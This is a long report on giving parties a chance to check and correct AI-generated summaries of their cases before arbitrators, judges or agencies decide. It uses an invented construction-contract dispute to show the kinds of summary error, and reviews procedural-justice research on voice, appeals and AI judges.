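# Letting affected people correct how an AI system represents their case

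## What it means to check and correct an AI's summary of one's case

Judges, arbitrators, benefit offices and employers often decide a case from a summary rather than the full file. AI systems now do some of this summarising. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a Dutch pilot in which an AI system helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases. It also describes INACIA, a Brazilian system that assesses the legal merits of cases, labels each one "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive", and gives reasons for the label.

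In this report, "the party" means the person or organisation that the AI system describes and the decision affects. A party check lets the party see the summary before the decision and confirm it, comment on it or change it. Some systems already include one, such as the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations. A party check might improve the record, because a party knows its own case and may catch mistakes. It might also lead people to think better of the process, whether or not the record improves, because it gives them voice, meaning a chance to put their case to the decision-maker. These two claims need separate evidence.

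### A claim for $40,000

An invented dispute illustrates these distinctions. An electrical subcontractor is wiring an office floor when the architect moves a wall. The general contractor's site supervisor tells the subcontractor's foreman to reroute the cables, and the crew does so. Nobody writes anything down, although the contract requires a written order for extra work. The subcontractor bills $40,000, the contractor refuses to pay, and the two firms go to an arbitrator.

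In its submission, the subcontractor argues that the supervisor ordered the work orally on 3 March and signed the crew's daily timesheets during the work. It adds that the contractor had already paid for two oral orders on the same job, and so had given up the right to insist on written ones. The contractor replies that the supervisor had no authority to order extras. An AI system summarizes these arguments for the arbitrator, beginning with "The subcontractor seeks $40,000 for extra work that the contractor never approved."

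That sentence distorts the subcontractor's whole case, which is that the contractor approved the work orally. The summary replaces that claim with the contractor's defence, as though both firms agreed on it.

A summary can go wrong in other ways. It can omit evidence, such as the signed timesheets. It can invent a statement, such as "the subcontractor concedes that it should have asked for a written order", when the subcontractor conceded nothing of the kind. It can also get the emphasis wrong, which is harder to identify. If a summary had six sentences on the missing paperwork and half a sentence on the supervisor's instruction, the arbitrator would think the case is about paperwork. Yet every word could be true, leaving the subcontractor no false sentence to strike out.

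### What counts as a correction

Suppose the subcontractor now gets a text box and types, "This is wrong. The work was approved." The subcontractor could mean at least two things.

The subcontractor may mean that the summary misreports its argument, and on that question it is the authority, or very nearly. Some institutions have rules that reflect this. The boards that review discharges from the US military sometimes alter or leave out an issue that an applicant has raised, and the applicant may complain. If the hearing record is ambiguous about whether the applicant agreed to the change, the US federal regulations in the eCFR require the board to resolve the ambiguity in the applicant's favour. Anyone else who makes the same complaint has to set out facts showing a reasonable likelihood that it is true.

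The subcontractor may instead mean that the contractor did approve the work. The subcontractor has no special authority on this question, because the supervisor was there too. The arbitrator needs timesheets, messages or witnesses, along with the contractor's answer to them. Rewriting the line as "the contractor approved the work" would let one side decide the main point in dispute. It would be better to attribute the claims, which represents both firms faithfully without settling the dispute. The summary could read, "The subcontractor says that the supervisor ordered the work orally, and the contractor says that the supervisor had no authority to do so."

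Parties will also use the box for a third purpose, which is to add new arguments. The subcontractor may read the summary, see that its case looks weak, and add that the contractor has benefited from the rerouted cables and ought to pay for them on that ground alone. This could be a good argument, and the arbitrator may be right to allow it, but it is new rather than a correction, so the contractor must have a chance to reply. The difference also matters to researchers, because a study that counts every edit as a repaired error will overstate how many errors there were.

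It is not always clear whether a party is correcting a misreported argument or making a new one. Fidelity means how closely a summary matches what the party said or holds, and these can differ. Suppose the subcontractor always believed that the earlier payments changed the terms of the contract, but its submission mentions the payments only in passing. A summary that leaves the point out may match the submission but not what the subcontractor believes. Whoever designs the check has to decide whether to treat an edit adding the point as a correction or as a late argument.

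### Data, summary and decision

A summary comes between the case file and the decision, and any of the three can contain a mistake. If a person's timesheets never reached the file, or a scanning error turned $40,000 into $4,000, the summary may accurately reflect a file that is incomplete or wrong. Editing only the summary leaves the file unchanged, so the next summary the system makes from it will contain the same mistake.

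Correcting a summary is also different from contestability, the usual name for the ability to challenge an automated decision after it is made. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, separate contestability from two narrower ideas, recourse and appeal. Some computer scientists use "recourse" for a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs, for instance by paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. This use of the term assumes the original decision was correct. Others have pointed out that the decision may rest on "faulty or incomplete" data, in which case the person needs an appeal. Lyons and colleagues take contestability to be broader than either, because it also requires a way to lodge the challenge and a process for reviewing it.

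European law has so far concentrated on this later stage. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. But it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so it doesn't apply when an arbitrator reads an AI summary and then rules. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does cover systems that only assist a judge. It entitles the person to an explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of "the decision taken", but that explanation comes after the decision, when it is too late for a party to check the summary.

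A disability case from the 1970s shows that correcting a summary may do little to change the outcome. Under the American procedure described in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a state agency that thought a worker had recovered sent him a summary of the evidence and let him review the file before it made a final determination. According to the Social Security Administration, George Eldridge replied in writing, disputing one characterisation of his medical condition and saying that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The state agency then determined that his disability had ceased. The result doesn't show whether the agency accepted his point but found it immaterial, or never weighed it.

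### Three meanings of accuracy, and fairness

"Accuracy" is therefore too vague to describe what a party check might improve. In the subcontractor's case, it could refer to any of the first three rows below.

| Term | The question it answers | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the summary match what the subcontractor argued? | Compare it with the submission, or ask the subcontractor |
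| Factual accuracy | Did the supervisor order the work on 3 March? | Weigh timesheets, messages and witnesses |
| Decision accuracy | Is the award the one that full and correct information would support? | Compare it with a ruling on the complete facts, which outside an experiment nobody usually has |
| Perceived fairness | How fair do the two firms think the procedure was? | Ask them, usually on a rating scale |

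(Researchers in explainable AI also use the word "fidelity", for how far an explanation reveals the way a system really works. That is a separate matter.)

These measures can change independently. Suppose the subcontractor gets the opening sentence changed, so that the summary now reports its claim that the supervisor ordered the work. This increases the summary's fidelity. But if the foreman has confused two conversations and the supervisor gave no such order, the summary faithfully reports a false claim, and the arbitrator is no closer to knowing what happened on site.

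Or suppose the supervisor did give the order and the corrected record shows it, but the contract's requirement that such orders be in writing is valid and the earlier payments did not weaken it. The claim then fails whether or not the error is corrected, so decision accuracy does not change. Accuracy could even fall while fidelity rises, if only one firm checks its summary. The arbitrator would then read a careful statement of the subcontractor's case next to a careless one of the contractor's, and might favor the subcontractor for that reason.

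Perceived fairness is even more loosely tied to whether the summary was checked and corrected. The subcontractor might skim the summary, miss the fact that the timesheets are absent, press "confirm" and be satisfied. It might make an excellent correction that nobody reads. It might also get every error fixed, lose anyway, and rate the procedure as a sham.

Perceived fairness still matters. Tyler and Mentovich (2023) argue in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that regulation works largely because people willingly consent to what legal authorities tell them, and that this willingness depends on trust and a sense of obligation to those authorities. There is also a moral case for letting people answer that doesn't depend on fairness ratings or error rates. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish the instrumental value of contesting an AI's output, which is correcting errors, from its intrinsic value,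 which is respecting the litigant's dignity. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, likewise has separate principles for participation and accuracy. Someone who holds the dignity view could support letting parties check the summary even if this corrected no errors, though presumably not if the decision-maker ignored the results.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from the legal rule that a decision-maker must hear both sides. Kanda, a police inspector in Malaya who was dismissed after disciplinary proceedings, was in a position close to that of a party facing an AI summary. ICLR's *Kanda v Govt of Malaya* (1962) records that the officer who judged the charge had received the findings of a board of inquiry, but Kanda had not. In *Kanda v Government of the Federation of Malaya* (1962), Lord Denning wrote that a right to be heard is worth something only if the accused knows what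 statements affect him and then gets "a fair opportunity to correct or contradict them".

The rule guarantees only an opportunity to respond. In a university disciplinary case, LawNet's *The University of Ceylon Appellant and E. F. W. Fernando Respondent*, the judges applied much the same test. They found no breach when the plaintiff did not cross-examine an important witness, because he had never asked to. By that standard, a party who clicks "confirm" without reading the summary has received everything the law requires, even though the errors remain. The older cases also concern allegations made by other people, whereas an AI summary restates the party's own submissions and does not come from an opponent. Applying the rule to summaries is therefore an extension. It is a fairly natural one, because the words "never approved" in a summary damage the subcontractor as much as a hostile witness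 would, and without a party check the subcontractor may never learn of them.

In the 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker classified procedures by who controls what. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes their term "decision control" as the degree to which the disputants can dictate the outcome themselves, and "process control" as control over the "development and selection of information" on which the decision will rest. In an American or English adversarial trial, the parties have much of the process control and the court has decision control. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, the court has both. A party check gives the party a small amount of process control. The subcontractor can alter what the arbitrator reads, after a machine has made the first selection, but has no say in what the arbitrator concludes.

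Thibaut and Walker found that disputants preferred procedures in which they could present their own evidence, and thought them fairer, even when someone else decided the verdict. Their explanation, as Bobocel and Gosse report in *Procedural Justice*, was that control over the process gives people indirect control over the result. Later experiments on voice tested this explanation at length, but an early finding already complicates it. In a study described by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues in *Procedure* (1976), disputants with the evidence on their side were more willing than those with the evidence against them to let a third party control both the evidence and the decision. People may want to help shape the record because they hope to improve their chances, not necessarily because they want it to be accurate.

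Thibaut and Walker treated truth and justice as separate aims, and thought that a neutral investigator was better placed to establish facts than parties with process control. Sevier recounts an experiment behind this view, in which participants gathered facts for a court either as one side's advocate or as an impartial investigator. The two groups were about equally diligent, but the advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. In another experiment, however, the outcomes of similar earlier cases swayed decision-makers in an inquisitorial procedure but not those who heard two opposing sides. A party checking an AI's summary of their case will therefore probably not volunteer damaging facts, but may be the only one with a reason to object when the summary treats an unusual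 case as a typical one.

The word "correctability" comes from the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. The procedure should be consistent across people and over time. It should suppress bias from self-interest and preconceptions. It should be accurate, based on as much good information and informed opinion as possible. It should be correctable, with opportunities to modify and reverse wrong decisions. It should be representative, reflecting the concerns of everyone the decision may affect, and ethical by the standards those people accept.

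Correctability in this sense is about reversing decisions, so it fits an appeal better than a party check. Leventhal thought his rules could apply at different phases of a procedure, and a check on the summary arguably reflects his rules on accuracy and representativeness as much as correctability. But in his model all six rules, even accuracy, describe what makes a procedure *seem* fair. Leventhal's list was largely speculative when he published it, as Bobocel and Gosse point out, though later studies have supported it.

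One of those studies, *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988), looked at error correction directly. It used telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, 652 of whom had had a recent and substantial encounter with the police or the courts. Seven things contributed independently to whether these 652 people thought the authorities had acted fairly, including the opportunity to get errors corrected. Most of them had called the police or been stopped by them, and only 23 percent had been to court, so the finding is not limited to formal hearings. But the study relied on the citizens' own accounts, which could not establish whether the officials had got the facts right. People who thought the police had been fair may also, for that reason, remember having had more chance to correct them.

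## Experiments on having a say before human decision-makers

Unlike Tyler's Chicago interviews, an experiment lets the researcher choose who gets to speak and keep the result the same for everyone. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1970s, mostly with students and often in made-up disputes. Participants usually think a procedure is fairer when they have had a say in it. Far fewer of the experiments checked whether the decision-maker ended up better informed.

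### Simulated trials

Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments in a 1975 book, which Diamond and Zeisel reviewed chapter by chapter two years later in *Book Review*. In one experiment, students took part in a hypothetical case of business espionage. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and others did not know. Each went through an adversarial or inquisitorial trial and then heard a verdict. Both the accused students and the observers preferred the adversarial trial.

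Winning mattered too, but according to Menke (1990), in *Voice Content*, Walker, LaTour, Lind and Thibaut separated its effect from that of the procedure in 1974 and found that the procedure made a difference of its own. People thought even the verdict was fairer if it came from an adversarial trial. A later experiment, *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, was designed to make the accusation feel real. Its 111 subjects, all male students, believed they were charged with wrongdoing that they knew they had not committed. The researchers asked some of them about the trial before the verdict and others afterwards, so that relief or anger at the verdict could not affect every answer. Menke counts this experiment among the studies in which people rated procedures with voice as fairer than similar procedures without it.

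An adversarial trial differs from an inquisitorial one in several ways, so it isn't obvious what people like about it. To find out, LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, put 99 male students who believed they were innocent on trial under one of four procedures, while 124 other students watched. Thibaut and Walker's book also takes up this question. There, three changes each raised the satisfaction of the accused by the same amount: having two lawyers instead of one, having a lawyer who worked for the accused rather than for the judge, and choosing that lawyer oneself. Only the addition of a second lawyer made the observers more satisfied.

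This makes it harder to apply the trial experiments to a party check. Part of what the accused students liked was having an ally, and a text box under an AI summary doesn't provide one. Another result in the book fits poorly with the idea that people simply want control. Thibaut and Walker had the judge act either very actively or very passively and expected people to feel less in control under the active judge, but the judge's behavior made no difference to how just the trial seemed.

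Diamond and Zeisel's main objection was that the experiments sometimes caricatured the inquisitorial trial. In real continental courts, both sides have lawyers, who suggest most of the evidence and can ask their own questions once the judge has finished. In some of the experiments, the judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties, and stopped when he thought he knew enough. It would be rash to conclude from these experiments that American trials are better than European ones. The caricature is more realistic for AI summaries, though. If a model summarises a claimant's file for an official and the claimant never sees the summary, the claimant has about as little say as anyone in those experiments.

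Students in France and Germany preferred adversarial trials, as did students in England and the United States, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the preference. But they were all students, and Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether people with a college education might be less willing than others to hand a decision to somebody else.

Some of the book's experiments measured information rather than feelings. In one, students acting as either advocates or neutral investigators bought facts with points that would otherwise count towards their pay. Advocates bought more facts than neutral investigators when only a quarter of the facts favoured their client. They also slanted their presentation less when the opponent was an advocate too. If parties behave similarly, the one whose summary looks worst will check it most carefully, and offering the check to both sides should produce a less slanted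 record than offering it to one. Diamond and Zeisel doubted the result about effort because a real lawyer with many cases might give up on the weak ones. That objection applies less to a party, who usually has only one case.

In another experiment, the decision-maker heard 25 statements for each side, and the side that went last had more influence. The position of a correction could therefore matter as well as its content. An arbitrator who reads the summary first and the subcontractor's objections afterwards may give the objections extra weight just because they came last.

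### A say that comes too late

This research took the word "voice" from Albert Hirschman, who used it in 1970 for dissatisfied customers who try to change things instead of going elsewhere. Robert Folger took up the idea in a 1977 experiment on unfair pay, in which only some of the underpaid workers could tell the person dividing the money what share they thought was fair. Two years later, Folger and three colleagues named the "fair process effect". As Menke describes it, people who do the same work for the same reward are more satisfied if they think the procedure was fair.

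In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested Thibaut and Walker's idea that people value a say because it lets them influence the result. An experimenter set a performance goal for 179 students. One group could give its opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, a second could give its opinion only afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, and a third had no say. The researchers also varied whether the students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

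The students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. If people valued voice only for its influence on the decision, the students who spoke afterwards should have rated the procedure no fairer than the silent students did. They might even have rated it less fair, since an invitation to comment on a settled matter can seem like a waste of time.

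However, influence probably explains why speaking before the decision did better than speaking afterwards, and the students' sense of control accounted for some, but not all, of the effect of voice. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) also point out in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect the outcome, so some of the students in the second group may still have hoped that the experimenter would relent.

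A field experiment found a similar benefit from having a say after the decision, measured in behaviour rather than ratings. Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2017), in *More Money, More Problems?*, studied an Indian clothing manufacturer where more workers quit after a scheduled pay rise, especially those who had expected a rise of a different size. Just after the rise, a randomly chosen group of workers received a survey asking for feedback on their job conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction. The survey prevented almost all of the extra resignations. It could not change the rise, although workers may reasonably have hoped that complaining about a supervisor would help later.

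This implies that a party check could be popular even if it were badly timed. If the subcontractor saw the summary only after the arbitrator had ruled, it might still feel better treated for having had the chance to object, but the objection would not make the ruling more accurate unless the arbitrator was willing to reopen the case.

### Better results or a sign of standing

Researchers call Thibaut and Walker's explanation instrumental because it treats voice as a means to a better outcome. The main alternative is that people take an invitation to speak as a sign that the group and its authorities respect their opinion and regard them as full members. The two explanations are compatible, and most people presumably want both a better outcome and respect, but the explanations lead to different expectations about a party check.

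| Situation | If people mainly want a better result | If people mainly want recognition |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's summaries rarely contain errors | The check loses most of its value | The check keeps its value |
| The party sees the summary only after the ruling | The check is worth little unless the ruling can change | The check is still worth something |
| The party learns that nobody read its correction | This matters if the correction could have changed the result | This is an insult whatever the result |
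| The arbitrator accepts the correction but rules against the party | The party is disappointed | The party may still feel that the arbitrator listened |

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) uses the contrast in the first row to test the two explanations in automated hiring. Hildreth and colleagues tested them with human decision-makers, in a creativity contest. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the half with the most creative answers. Some students then wrote about why their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that the experimenters normally asked for this but would skip it this time, and wrote about their home towns instead.

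The students who had explained themselves were more confident of winning, scoring 0.21 on a standardised scale against −0.30 for the others, although half of them had to lose whatever they wrote. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Their greater confidence did not account for the higher fairness ratings, so in this experiment, at least, having a say raised the two separately.

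A second experiment, with 355 participants, added a group that wrote about their home towns without ever hearing that anyone could explain their work. It also measured how respected and valued people felt. The results, again on eight-point scales, were:

| Group | Fairness of the procedure | Feeling of respect |
|---|---|---|
| Explained their work | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| Never heard of the chance to explain | 6.28 | 5.49 |
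| Heard that they would not get the usual chance | 6.09 | 5.23 |

Feeling respected accounted for the difference in perceived fairness between people who explained their work and those who were told they would not get the chance. This supports the explanation based on standing. But it did not account for the smaller difference between people who explained their work and those who never knew about the chance. Much of the effect may therefore come from feeling slighted by a refusal rather than feeling valued by an invitation. The measures also overlap. Someone who agrees that "the experimenter cares about my well-being" is likely to say that the experimenter treated them fairly, and it is hard to know which opinion led to the other.

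An organisation that gives its decision-makers AI summaries without announcing it might hear few complaints, because people don't resent lacking a check they have never heard of. Complaints would be more likely once checks became normal elsewhere. Discussing their own results, Hildreth and colleagues similarly suggest that having no say would hurt more in settings where people expect one.

In the first experiment, the experimenters picked the winners at random, without judging the creativity of the answers, and disclosed this at the end. The students' explanations could not have made the decisions more accurate, but the students who wrote them still thought the procedure was fairer. Likewise, a rise in fairness ratings after a party check is introduced would not be evidence that anyone had used the corrections.

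Having a say also did not make up for losing. In the second experiment, winners rated the whole experience, including the experimenter, at 6.17 and losers at 5.51, a gap about twice as large as the one between people who explained their work and people who did not. If the subcontractor loses its $40,000, a well-designed check will probably improve its opinion of the arbitration only a little.

Other experiments support one explanation or the other, without ruling either out. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2004), in *Group belongingness and procedural justice*, found that voice affected people's reactions more after their peers had included them in a group than after being left out. This fits the idea of standing, since a sign of membership should mean more to someone who feels like a member. It also suggests that a party check might do more for an employee dealing with an employer than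 for a stranger dealing with a distant agency.

Menke, however, found support for both explanations. He asked 104 students to react to a simulated performance appraisal, varying whether their comments seemed able to influence the result and how fairly the person in charge treated them. Each factor raised their ratings of the procedure's fairness. Menke also analysed what the students wrote, which is unusual in this field, and detected no difference in content between the conditions. If that holds for party checks, an institution could not tell from the corrections it receives whether people trust it to act on them.

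### When a say makes things worse

Having a say can also increase resentment. Folger and his colleagues called this the frustration effect, and reported it in the same 1979 work that named the fair process effect. When people learned that a peer also thought their pay was unfair, those who had complained without success were more dissatisfied than those who had been given no say. Someone who speaks and loses can no longer blame the result on a misunderstanding. A subcontractor that corrects the AI system's summary of its case, loses, and then hears from other subcontractors that the ruling was absurd would be in a similar position.

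A worse case is what researchers call pseudo-voice, in which a decision-maker invites people to speak but does not intend to consider what they say. A worker in a Dutch textile printing factory described it to interviewers as being asked for an opinion after everything had already been agreed. In a party check, pseudo-voice could be a comment box whose contents never reach the arbitrator, or arrive as an attachment that nobody opens.

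Researchers surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation to look for harm from pseudo-voice. The employees rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees who reported more opportunity tended to speak up more, and those who spoke up more tended to report less conflict. The link between opportunity and speaking up was weaker among employees who thought their manager disregarded their input.

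The researchers concluded that giving people a say backfires when they think it is fake, but their figures don't show that a fake opportunity to speak is worse than none. They show only that the benefit of having an opportunity shrank as perceived disregard rose, until the analysis could no longer detect it. Everyone answered at a single point in time, so conflict in a team might have discouraged people from speaking up, rather than the reverse. Respondents also reported only whether managers used people's input, so the survey could not distinguish managers who never meant to use it from those who were too busy.

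The same researchers also questioned 14 managers, who reported disregarding employees' views slightly more than employees had noticed (2.50 against 2.08 on a seven-point scale). With so few managers, this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the possibility that decision-makers can gain goodwill by letting people speak while ignoring most of what they say. The researchers expected employees to notice this eventually because they deal with the same manager repeatedly. A benefit claimant or a party to a single arbitration may never deal with the same decision-maker again.

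They therefore advised managers to show people how their input was used. For a party check, that could mean telling the subcontractor which of its corrections the arbitrator accepted and why the others failed. This would let the subcontractor find out whether anyone had read its corrections, which it could not learn from the fairness ratings alone.

### Answering one's own appraisal

A performance appraisal resembles an AI summary more than a creativity contest does, because the employee is responding to someone else's account of them. In *Due-Process in Performance-Appraisal*, Taylor and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers either to their organisation's existing appraisal system or to a new one based on due process. In appraisals, this legal term usually means that employees know the standards in advance, can give their own view and challenge the manager's,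 and receive a rating based on evidence.

The employees in the new system got lower ratings than those in the old one, but they thought the system was fairer and the appraisals more accurate, had a better opinion of their managers, and were more inclined to stay in their jobs. These results are hard to explain if people like having a say only because it gets them what they want. They are also a good sign for party checks in general, because they come from real jobs in which the ratings had consequences.

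Whether the appraisals became more accurate is less certain. Employees believed they had, but people who like a system may also credit it with accuracy. A better clue is that managers using the new system reported distorting their appraisals less to serve their own interests. If managers had previously inflated ratings to avoid arguments, honest ratings would be lower, and they were lower under the new system. But managers who had become harsher would also have given lower ratings, and the managers' account of their own honesty isn't enough to show which happened.

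The new system also changed several things at once. Employees may have liked the advance notice, the hearing, the use of evidence or the extra attention from their managers. An organisation that only added a correction box to an AI-written appraisal would be using a small part of the system Taylor and colleagues tested, and might not get the same results.

### Hearing one's own words back

Good listeners, including trained mediators and therapists, often restate what someone has said. This is probably the closest human counterpart to an AI summary, since the speaker hears someone else describe their position and can object. For *Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing* (2012), Seehausen and colleagues interviewed 20 people about a conflict in their own lives. After each answer, the interviewer either paraphrased it or silently took notes. People reported feeling less negative after a paraphrase,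 but they were also more physically aroused, with a faster heart rate and a stronger skin response.

In *Active Listening in Peer Interviews* (2010), Weger, Castle and Emmett had interviewers either paraphrase what students told them or respond with simple acknowledgements. Students whose interviewers paraphrased liked them more, but felt no better understood and were no more satisfied with the conversation. An institution that asks parties only whether they liked its AI summariser could therefore easily mistake their approval for a sense of being understood.

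Both experiments measured how the speaker reacted to the paraphrase, not whether it was accurate. This difference matters more for an AI summary than for a conversation, because the arbitrator may read the summary instead of the original.

Nearly all the research on voice omits the step of letting people correct a record of what they said. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students gave their opinions on a goal, and Hildreth and colleagues' students argued for their own ideas, but neither experiment gave the students a written account of what they had said and let them correct it. Taylor and colleagues came closer, but their employees were disputing a manager's judgement of their work, which is more a question of fact and opinion than of whether someone's words were represented faithfully. A proper test of a party check would compare the summary with the person's original statement, before and after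 the correction, in a case with a known right answer. Thibaut and Walker made a similar kind of measurement fifty years ago when they counted the facts that reached the court, but later experiments mostly measured how fair people thought the process was.

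## Experiments on hearings and appeals when an AI decides

The students in the voice experiments were dealing with other people. Someone invited to speak to a machine has less reason to take the invitation as a sign of respect, so it isn't obvious that having a say would still make the process seem fairer. Research on how people judge algorithmic decisions is fairly new. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found only 39 studies of how fair people think such decisions are, and most looked at the fairness of the results, not the procedure. Several experiments have since added a hearing or an appeal, usually by describing one to participants and asking what they think of it.

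### Would people want an appeal if the AI rarely made mistakes?

If people want a say mainly to fix mistakes, they should want it more when there are more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,919 American job seekers, three-quarters of whom said an AI had evaluated them before.

Each job seeker made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers set six features of each system at random. One was who made the decision, and another was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent). The other four were an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

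| Feature | Increase in the chance of choosing the system | Change in that increase as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes the decision, with AI help | 0.272 | −0.046 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 0.156 | +0.001 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 |

People chose systems with an appeal about 58 percent of the time and systems without one about 42 percent of the time. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent raised the chance that people chose a system by 28.5 percentage points, and offering an appeal had just over half that effect. But people did not value an appeal more when the system made three times as many mistakes.

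A rough calculation shows how surprising that is. Each percentage point of error lowered the chance that a system was chosen by about 0.014. Suppose applicants expected appeals to undo half of all wrongful rejections. Adding an appeal to a system with 10 percent errors would then be like removing 5 points of error, which would raise that chance by about 0.07. With 30 percent errors, it would be like removing 15 points, which would raise the chance by about 0.21. The effect of an appeal should therefore have been about 0.14 larger at the higher error rate, but it was only 0.001 larger.

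An experiment can also miss a real increase because it is too small or too noisy, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there was none. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they chose 0.05 as the largest change in either direction that they would call negligible. They then ran two tests, one to rule out a larger increase and one to rule out a larger decrease. Passing both means that the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. For the appeal, the interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, so the result would have passed even with a limit of 0.03.

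The limit of 0.05 is a matter of judgement, and a fairly generous one, since it is about a third of the appeal's total value. The interval is more informative. Its upper end, an increase of 0.022, would be expected if applicants thought that appeals reversed about 8 percent of wrongful rejections. Such an appeal should be worth only about 0.02 in a system with 20 percent errors, but applicants valued the appeal at 0.156. On this simple model, fixing errors therefore explains at most about a seventh of the value they placed on it.

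Applicants' confidence in appeals may depend on how often the system errs, but the model treats it as constant. Someone who reads that an employer wrongly rejects 30 percent of good candidates could reasonably doubt that its appeals are any better. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that people might take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Either belief could hide a real interest in fixing errors. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that people value appeals simply in proportion to the system's mistakes, but it doesn't show that they value appeals as a mark of respect. It also doesn't show what people would want from a nearly perfect system, because even the most accurate system in the experiment rejected one good candidate in ten.

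A result about human involvement points the same way. Applicants slightly preferred a system in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided to one in which the AI screened people out first. Only the first lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject, so it should be the better safeguard against wrongful rejections. Yet the preference for it did not grow as errors became more common. (The fall of 0.046 in the table is less certain, because it was no longer clear under a different statistical model.)

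The choices were also hypothetical and required nothing of the participants, who read only that an appeal was "available". Real appeals take time and effort and may fail. Participants also could not turn down both systems. And because the appeal went to a human, they may have valued it partly for involving a person, which a party check that sends corrections back to the AI would not do.

Participants in the survey rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but rated the legitimacy of such hiring at only 2.85. People who need a job or a benefit will go through a process that they don't accept, so the number of people who use a party check doesn't show that they accept it.

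### A hearing before a robot judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked with a capable AI. In the first, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, release on bail or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decided his case, and he always lost. The bail story, for instance, described both decision-makers as highly accurate.

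In some versions, John got a hearing. If the judge was an algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could consider them and assess his credibility and emotions. In some versions, anyone could follow the judge's reasoning step by step.

Participants rated the human judge's procedure 0.466 points fairer than the AI judge's on a seven-point scale. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.297 points, and reasoning that was easy to follow raised them by 0.305. The gap between human and AI judges was about the same in a dispute over a camera as in a case carrying up to fifteen years in prison, although one might expect people to object more to an AI judge when the stakes are higher and the questions are moral.

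The second experiment used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.578 this time, and a hearing added 0.287. The average ratings, calculated from the published estimates, were:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Holding a hearing narrowed the AI judge's gap with the human judge only when the human judge didn't hold one too. With no hearings, the AI judge was 0.52 points behind. The gap fell to 0.29 points when only the AI judge held a hearing, but was 0.65 points when both did. The hearing seems to have helped the human judge slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This difference looked larger in the first experiment, where a hearing added 0.47 points for human judges and only 0.13 for AI judges, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

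In the comparison more favourable to the AI judge, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting", they found no significant difference between an AI judge that held a hearing and reasoned clearly and a human judge who did neither. They did not run an equivalence test, so a small gap may remain. The idea could suit an agency that now decides cases on paper and has no staff to hear people, but it offers little to a claimant who can already talk to an official.

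The researchers also tried to find out why people preferred human judges. They asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case (voice). Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3 percent, understanding for 12.0 percent, and voice for only 2.0 percent. People seem to have worried more that the machine would get the case wrong or overlook something than that John couldn't speak.

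This part of the study was exploratory. The researchers could randomly assign the type of judge but not participants' beliefs about it. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it as less accurate, thorough and fair for that reason, in which case those beliefs would not explain the dislike. The participants were also judging someone else's treatment, and a person whose own freedom is at stake may care more about being able to speak.

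If the finding is right, though, a party check could help in a way that a hearing does not. A hearing lets John talk, but he can't tell what the algorithm took from what he said. A summary would show him whether it had registered that his family depends on his income. If it had not, the check might rightly reduce his confidence in the system.

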